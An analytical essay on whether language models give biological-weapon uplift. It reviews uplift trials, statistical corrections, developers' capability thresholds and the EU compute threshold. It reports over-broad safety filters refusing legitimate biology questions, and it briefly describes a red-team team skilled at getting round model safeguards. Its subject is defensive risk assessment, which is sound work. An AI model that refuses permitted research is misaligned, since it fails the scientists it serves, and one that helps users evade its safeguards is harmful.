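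The individual teams' scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The exercise therefore could not rule out a modest benefit, and it had only about an even chance of detecting a gain of one point. But it did rule out an average gain of 3.5 points, the amount needed to make the typical plan satisfactory. This is useful evidence for the narrow claim that these models did not enable these teams to write workable plans.

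Some of the result may reflect the models' safeguards rather than a lack of capability. One model refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to searching the internet. This would matter in an EU exemption request, where safeguards do not count.

The choice of participants also made a large difference. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Its score may be inflated, because only four experts judged its plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team seems to have done well mainly because it read published research carefully, rather than because of the model.

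### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published its own trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks for up to five hours. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

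On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It called the result inconclusive and acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The experts' larger gain could have come from either their training or the unrestricted model.

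OpenAI's finding of no significant gain depended on a Bonferroni correction. The study measured performance in five ways on five tasks in two groups, which allows 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each needed a P value below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only comparison.

Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the correction was a mistake because the trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. This is a good objection if OpenAI had planned total accuracy as its main test, but the comparison would be much weaker evidence if someone chose it after seeing the results. OpenAI's report does not identify a main test chosen in advance.

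A correction can make a trial more or less cautious, depending on the trial's starting assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that a dangerous capability is present, so their correction makes it harder to declare a model safe, whereas OpenAI assumed that GPT-4 had no effect, so its correction made danger harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, writing that missing a real danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

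Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worryingly high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Only five people reached that score in total, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin tosses landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. The trial gave some reason to worry about how much GPT-4 could help experts, but it was inconclusive.

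### How "not significant" became "no risk"

Summaries of both studies made stronger claims than the results supported. RAND's abstract states that using the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's announcement as saying that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The exercise compared only written plans, and it could not have measured a small change even in those. The announcement also generalized from two 2023 models to all language models. Mouton was more careful, telling DailyAI that future models might be able to help.

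OpenAI's result changed in a similar way when it was reported. A newsletter item headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk", although OpenAI had measured only how well people found information and had called its result inconclusive.

Walsh argued that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's trial, where people with the model scored higher. It is less relevant to RAND's, where teams with a model scored slightly lower, because a significant result in that direction would have been more reassuring.

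The same kind of mistake still occurs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people used the company's Beam model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't show whether either model is more useful than a search engine.

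### Eight sets of computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger effect. The researchers, most of them from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight sets of test problems, all done on computers.

Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the short written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems. Most of them did one task under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

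Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
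| DNA design (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | No comparison |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

The novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices probably had longer, since Scale AI reports that the researchers recorded the novices' progress every half hour. This weakens the comparison with experts but not the one between the two groups of novices.

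The exception was the long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues think models made no difference there because both groups received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. That would suggest much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right knowledge. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

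The study's confidence interval may understate the uncertainty, because six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people, who each answered many questions. The study estimates fairly precisely how much models helped those ten people, but other novices might use them better or worse. The participants also knew when they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

A more skilled user might have gained more. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Some novices evidently rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

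### Similar models in the laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used nearly the same models, but its best estimate was only a 1.42-fold increase in beginners' success on a typical task. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the success rate without models is 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to about a 2.4- to 5.3-fold increase, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Different models can't explain the gap, since those in the laboratory trial were, if anything, slightly newer.

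The laboratory trial's main outcome, completing three tasks, was harder to achieve, but that should make a real benefit look larger. If models doubled the chance of success on each of three independent tasks, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by eight. The laboratory trial also found fairly small differences on the individual tasks, so the choice of outcome explains why its estimates were imprecise better than it explains why they were low.

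A lack of practical skill is a more plausible explanation, since a novice can copy a model's answer to a written question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, similarly suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Practical skill cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the faulty cloning plans that Rodriguez and colleagues found came from work that could be done entirely on a computer. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' study, models were extremely helpful with another computer-based task, DNA design.

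The difference may be that Zhang and colleagues gave participants a precise question, whereas people in the laboratory had a goal and had to work out what to ask. That could have mattered a good deal, since the models of mid-2025 were worse than later ones at handling poorly written questions. An expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and included the facts needed to solve it, which may be the hardest part for a beginner. The people who did the DNA design task could also program, so they may have been better at using the models.

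### A planning study with 527 people

If written work were enough to produce a large effect, we would expect models to help people write attack plans too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with 527 people who had little or no relevant training. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, used an unnamed model before its release.

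Some participants wrote a plan with a search engine, and others wrote one with the model. A third group wrote a plan with a search engine and returned another day to improve it with the model. The first session lasted six hours and the second four. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model's help.

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the rating scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developers then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and it no longer exceeded the limits when they retested it.

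The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four. This is much stronger evidence than RAND's 12 teams provided, because 49 people used the model from the start and 90 planned without it. But "no material uplift" could still include a small uplift. OpenAI's gain of 0.88 points for experts was just under a tenth of the range of its 1-to-10 scale, so it would not have counted as material under this rule even if OpenAI had been certain it was real.

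Expert raters in Gupta and colleagues' study judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but the chemical plans showed no material uplift either. This suggests that people can get good instructions from a model without being able to turn them into a much better plan.

In 2024, RAND asked for complete plans and found no benefit, while OpenAI set specific research tasks and found a possible one. The 2026 studies show a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues asked for complete plans and found no material uplift in biology, while Zhang and colleagues asked specific questions and found a large benefit. Models may help most when someone has already divided the problem into clear questions, but the studies also differed in their models, participants and scoring.

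The planning studies are probably better evidence of how much a model would help an untrained attacker, because nobody would divide up the problem for them. A trained attacker could divide it up without help, so their gains might be closer to those on the specific questions. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, reasoning that such people can already plan an attack without a model, so their result does not show how much a model would help them plan faster or better.

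### Models that were old by publication

None of these studies tested the best models available when the results came out, except possibly the study by Gupta and colleagues, whose model is unnamed.

| Study | Published | Models | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | January 2024 | Two unnamed models, as of summer 2023 | About half a year or more |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 7 months |
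| Hong and colleagues | February 2026 | Mainly o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 9 to 11 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 9 to 11 months |
| Gupta and colleagues | July 2026 | Unnamed pre-release model | Unknown |

By December 2026, the main models in the two February studies were about a year and a half old. No public study appears to have compared people using the leading models of autumn 2026 with people using only the internet.

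Null results become outdated faster than positive ones. If a model from 2025 helped novices answer virology questions, a better model will probably help them at least as much, but a better model might help people plan an attack even if a model from 2023 did not. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Earlier models were most likely to fail at these tasks, so the old null results are a particularly poor guide to how newer models perform on them.

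In December 2025, RAND published a very different view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It cited conversations in which the models gave accurate technical guidance. These conversations show that the information was available from the models, but not that a beginner would have done better with them than with the internet. The paper doesn't overturn the 2024 exercise, which tested older models with different users.

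A null result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI tested GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, though it said these tools could make the model considerably more useful. People may also get better at using models. Most of RAND's teams ended up using the model for only selected parts of the work, and two years later the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study still often did worse than the models did alone. Users who learn when to trust the model might get much more from it.

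A null result is still more useful for judging weaker models, but only if the provider knows which model the researchers tested. The publisher of Harbour, the invented translation model, could compare its model with GPT-4 or o3 on biology questions, but not with the unnamed models in the RAND and Amazon studies. The results of those studies would therefore be of little use in an exemption request.

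## Developers' decisions on whether biological risk can be ruled out

Uplift studies take months and often end without a clear answer, but a developer with a finished model has to decide how to release it. The largest developers have policies that define a dangerous level of biological ability and require stronger safeguards for models that reach it. When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends mostly on whether the policy treats a model as safe or dangerous when its risk is uncertain.

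Suppose a developer's tests leave a 20% chance that its model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. One policy might require safeguards unless the developer has ruled out the danger, for example by showing that the probability is below 5%. Another might require them only once the developer has shown that the danger is present, with a probability above 95%. This model would need safeguards only under the first policy.

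| What the evidence shows | Safeguards if the developer must rule danger out | Safeguards if someone must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ruled out | No | No |
| Danger neither ruled out nor shown | Yes | No |
| Danger shown to be present | Yes | Yes |

The two policies differ only when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the first, the developer pays for safeguards that may be unnecessary, and people with honest questions get refusals. Under the second, the public is exposed to whatever the model can do until someone proves the danger. The first seems more reasonable for biological weapons. If safeguards would prevent an attack that does 100 times as much harm as they cost, they are worth having whenever the chance of that attack is above 1%.

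### Claude Opus 4 and the plans it helped people write

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The stronger protections it describes are AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines measures against misuse of the model for weapons with security against theft of its parameters.

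In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the most important tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the new model needed them, though it had not determined that it did.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers written virology problems, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the models, and a trial of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants in the trial had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections but had too many doubts to do the same for Opus 4. Its limit in this trial therefore fell between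 about 1.7 and 2.5 times the internet-only score, although the other tests also influenced the decision.

Ratios like these can mislead when the starting score is fairly high. Nobody can score more than 100%, so a model could at most have quadrupled a score of 25%. A developer that set its danger threshold at a fivefold gain would clear every model on this trial, however much help the model gave.

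The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which began the following month, also included Opus 4. It found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling, so waiting for the results would not have settled Anthropic's doubts.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the company's concern that Opus 4 might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan said, but the company thought the question was too close to rule the risk out. Anthropic could relax the protections later if further testing showed the model didn't need them. Precautionary decisions have this practical advantage when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can later tighten or relax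 its protections.

Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 at the time, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define each level before it reached the one below. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because a later revision had changed how the levels worked. A company can sensibly say that a model lacks an ability before deciding how it would handle a model that has it, but outsiders could not tell what Anthropic would have had to do if it had reached the opposite conclusion. That makes it hard to judge how much pressure Anthropic was under to conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

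### ChatGPT Agent and the price of saying "not sure"

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT Agent came from the same family as o3 but could also do long research tasks, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help novices enough to meet its definition of High capability in biology. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that rating.

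The two decisions had the same effect, but the companies explained them differently. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model in this position, whereas OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". A company can reverse a choice more easily than it can abandon a published rule, so a rule probably protects better against commercial pressure.

OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and in August it concluded that its retrained version of gpt-oss was below High too. These ratings and ChatGPT Agent's may all have been correct, since an agent with a browser and a terminal can do more than a model without them. When OpenAI couldn't rule out the risk for ChatGPT Agent, it could add safeguards and release the product. The same doubt about gpt-oss would have been a reason not to publish the model at all, because users can remove any safeguard. Developers therefore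 have the strongest motive to rule out the risk for open-weight models, which they can't withdraw after release.

Neither decision shows that the model was dangerous. The ASL-3 release does not prove that Opus 4 could help terrorists, just as a null result does not prove that a model is harmless. Still, a developer's statement that it could not rule out the danger is close to the opposite of what an exemption requires.

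### Anthropic's second line, for novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. By 2026, Anthropic had stopped arguing that its best models were below CB-1. It treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so its claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities are now about CB-2. OpenAI's claims about hacking similarly moved up from High to Critical.

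Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July 2026 it placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2, and it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

On 22 September, Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), this was because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's biology and chemistry tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Those weaknesses limited how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human expertise.

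Relying on a predecessor's assessment is sensible when the new model resembles it, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over, as with the Code of Practice's reference models. The growing list of models below CB-2 is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of separate assessments would be.

Anthropic also seems to have treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it had not determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. In 2026 it concluded that its models were below the CB-2 threshold despite being uncertain. A regulator applying the 2025 rule to Mythos 5 would want to know how a "much less clear" judgement could establish that the model was sufficiently far below the CB-2 threshold.

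The change may have mattered less in practice than on paper, because Anthropic put extra biological safeguards on its general-release models anyway. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it had concluded they met only the lower threshold. The post proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces specific obstacles to making a weapon. These levels would help outsiders, who can now see that a company is worried but not what would make it more worried.

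### Sixteen hours with Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the company's system card. Teams that included experts used the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. The scenarios appear to have been harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders then rated the teams' reports.

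The model clearly saved the teams time. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought the same. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimate implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times.

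No report on any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and judging what matters is a large part of their work, so the low feasibility scores are good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. They are less reassuring about teams that already have an expert, because a specialist who can reject the model's bad ideas might keep most of the time savings. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A model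 could save such a programme considerable time while remaining below CB-2.

The time savings are people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, and participants who have just finished a hard task with a tool may exaggerate how much they needed it. Teams also reported significant operational problems that came from the software around the model and not necessarily from the model itself. If better software closed this elicitation gap, feasibility scores might rise without any change to Mythos 5.2.

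Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, and thinks this modest improvement is unlikely to have made the difference. His agreement carries some weight because he disputes Anthropic's finding, in the same release, that the model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. But he wants the company to explain what score *would* have triggered CB-2, and describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes".

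He also doubts that these tests would give warning of a sudden change. Each new model scores a little higher, and somebody may eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back. Attackers with a year to work might find a method that teams with 16 hours do not.

This objection concerns how long a judgement like the one on Mythos 5.2 remains valid. It doesn't show that the judgement was wrong. The main reason for thinking the model safe is that it has specific weaknesses, and a clever user could compensate for them, for example by having a second model check its citations or asking an expert to rank its ideas.

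### When written tests stop helping

Expert exercises matter so much because many of the cheaper tests are now saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the tests can't distinguish a worrying model from a more worrying one. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on long written virology tasks. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Human experts scored about 22% on such questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

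Once a model passes an easy test, its developer can no longer cite failure as evidence of safety. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because making a weapon involves much more than answering questions. Harbour, the invented translation model, would probably still fail the written tests, so its publisher could cite the results as evidence of safety.

Some automated tests are still hard enough to detect improvement, at least for a few more releases. On a task that involved predicting what biological sequences do, Mythos Preview's average result beat three-quarters of a comparison group of top American specialists in machine learning and biology, but it did not consistently match the best tenth.

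Developers rely on human experts for the rest of the assessment. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model was probably below CB-2. But it argues that the conclusion depended too heavily on slow, subjective evaluations by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. If one expert in ten could get dangerous help from a model, there would be about a 73% chance that three experts would all fail to find it, and about a 35% chance that ten would. Experts who share methods and training would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same things.

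The reviewers also question one of the automated tests, a task on designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the humans received two to ten times as many resources as the model, and they would like to see how the model's score changes with more resources. They also found no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026, although Anthropic had released several stronger models since then.

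Developers can also survey their own employees. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the next major model reliably right.

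A survey of this kind has some value, since people who work with a model every day notice failures that no benchmark measures. But it records what employees believe rather than what the model can do, and it records their beliefs imprecisely. If the 16 respondents were a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view. A staff survey would be considerably weaker evidence about weapons, because Anthropic's employees see the model write code every day, but very few of them have any experience of what it takes to make a pathogen.

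### What caution costs biologists

Safeguards imposed under uncertainty often hinder legitimate work. When Fable 5 came out, it redirected what Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Fable 5 still refuses some work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, including in virology and toxicology.

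The false alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous and ordinary requests can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can describe a harmful project in the same terms as a medical one, so a filter strict enough to stop that attacker will also stop some pharmacologists.

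Developers can refuse fewer legitimate researchers by checking the user instead of the question. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Verified researchers then do paperwork instead of having their questions refused. This seems fairer than blocking everyone, though it favours established institutions over students and small laboratories, which may find it harder to prove who they are.

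These costs also affect how a developer interprets its evidence. A company that imposes safeguards when it is unsure of the risk loses customers, so it has a reason to conclude that the risk can be ruled out. The August cut does not appear to be an example, because Anthropic loosened the filters without claiming that the model had become less capable. A developer that wanted to remove its safeguards entirely would have to make that claim.

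### Developers as judges of their own models

In all of these cases, the company that would profit from a release also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. It is reasonable to revise a definition as understanding improves, but when a developer finds that its next models fall below a recently revised threshold, readers need to know whether those models would also have fallen below the old one.

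The conflict of interest makes some self-assessments more doubtful than others. A company that admits it can't rule out a danger is making a statement that will cost it money, which is a reason to believe it. The 2025 decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent were admissions of this kind, as is Anthropic's acknowledgement on its Claude Mythos 5.2 page that people could misuse the model's biological abilities to create dangerous weapons. The findings that models are below CB-2 spare the company whatever the higher threshold would require, so they need more outside checking than the admissions do, but they have received less so far.

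Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version to test for dangers such as those from autonomy. The review of that model found no sign that anyone outside the company had tested it for chemical and biological risk before release. Similarly, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but only for the model's effect on AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

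The reviewers suggest that outsiders could check a decision without repeating the experiments. An independent assessor could read all the unpublished data behind it, question the company and publish a conclusion about the risk. SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The method suits biology, where companies have good reasons not to publish details, and it would cost far less than another laboratory trial. It would show whether the company's experts agreed with each other and whether the published summary fairly represented their findings, but it would not reveal abilities that those experts had failed to draw out.

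## From exempting one model to raising the threshold

Evidence that fully justifies a developer's request to exempt one model may do very little to justify raising the compute threshold. A regulator that raises the threshold makes a claim about every model between the old line and the new one, including models that nobody has trained yet.

Harbour, the invented translation model, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates the same figure for xAI's Grok-2 and slightly more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because Harbour can't write a ten-line program, it would also exempt those models, along with any model a more skilled company trains with that much computation next year.

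### What clean tests of the whole band would show

Suppose a regulator tested every known model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and found none of them dangerous. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 23 models with estimated training compute in that range. By the same calculation as for a run of failed attempts, 23 tests that found no danger would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 12% of such models being dangerous. At that upper limit, about 24 of the next 200 models in the range would be dangerous.

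Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests never miss a danger and that future models will resemble past ones. The second assumption is weaker, because developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

A single dangerous model would refute the claim that the band is harmless, so a regulator should look first at the strongest models in it. An average score across the band would be of little use, because the low scores of twenty weak models from 2023 could hide the high score of one strong model from 2026.

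However, the regulator could raise the threshold without proving that the whole band is harmless. It could decide that missing a few dangerous models is acceptable if the duties are expensive and it has another way of catching those models. That claim is more modest, but it needs evidence about the costs and the other method, which capability tests cannot provide.

### The models between the two lines

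Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thought took less but could not confidently rule out. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only two of those were above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch AI calls speculative. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would therefore have exempted the other 23.

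Some of these models would be easy to exempt, but others would be much harder. Inflection-2, an easy case, dates from 2023 and used almost exactly 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and few people would now choose it over a free model.

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | At most 7.6 × 10^24 | After further training, about level with o3 on SecureBio's biology tests |
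| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | "At most a mild uplift" in OpenAI's 2024 trial |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Raised scores for planning to acquire a biological weapon from 25% to 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Raised the same scores to 63%, and Anthropic could not rule out the danger |

GPT-4 took nearly three times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-120b, but it came out more than two years earlier and is almost certainly the weaker model. A higher threshold would correctly exclude GPT-4, but it would still miss gpt-oss-120b, and that may be a mistake.

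Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stronger protections, is the most awkward case. Epoch AI estimates that training it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it would have exceeded a 10^26 threshold.

Many of the other estimates are rough too. When a developer does not publish enough detail, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known figures and found that it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

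If Epoch AI infers a model's computation from its scores, nobody can use that figure as independent evidence that more computation brings higher scores. A regulator would need the developers' own computation figures to know how well a 10^26 threshold would separate strong models from weak ones. The European Commission, unlike the public, can demand those figures.

The threshold could be raised from 10^25 to a value below 10^26, though 10^26 is usually the only alternative discussed. Nine of the 25 estimates are below 2 × 10^25, including those for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Doubling the threshold would exempt those nine models and still cover Sonnet 4, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which side of the new threshold the closest models fall on.

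### The European request and the Commission's review

In 2025, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called on the Commission to raise the threshold itself to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the EU's duties began to apply on 2 August. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended.

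Epoch AI's list supports the complaint about blunt coverage. But the same paper warns that a compute threshold can overlook "substantial performance gains that can be achieved with relatively less compute", and raising the threshold would make this worse. The paper also notes that a threshold may discourage developers just below it from making small safety improvements that would take them over it. This could happen at any threshold, so it counts against thresholds in general and doesn't favor 10^26.

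The paper accepts computation as the most practical measure for now and proposes an optional capability-based alternative. Because the alternative is optional, a provider would choose whichever test exempted its model, so it would free some models from the rules without bringing any others under them.

How such a route compares models also matters. In a related proposal about modified models, the paper suggests requiring only that a new version do no better than the original in a majority of benchmark categories. It lists six possible categories, including software engineering and the ability to plan and act with tools. A new version could meet this test by matching the original in the other four categories, even if it were far better in these two, which matter most for hacking.

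Changing which computation counts can shift a threshold without changing the number. The paper also proposes that the Commission exclude the computation developers use to generate artificial training data. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate such data and another 8 × 10^24 to train a model on it, the model is above the European threshold only if both amounts count.

Under Article 51, the Commission has to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Parliament or the member states can block the change. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make a model trained with that much compute more capable.

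By February 2026, the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission uses those criteria to designate individual models, this order is risky, because it would decide how many models to exempt before improving its means of bringing dangerous ones back under the rules.

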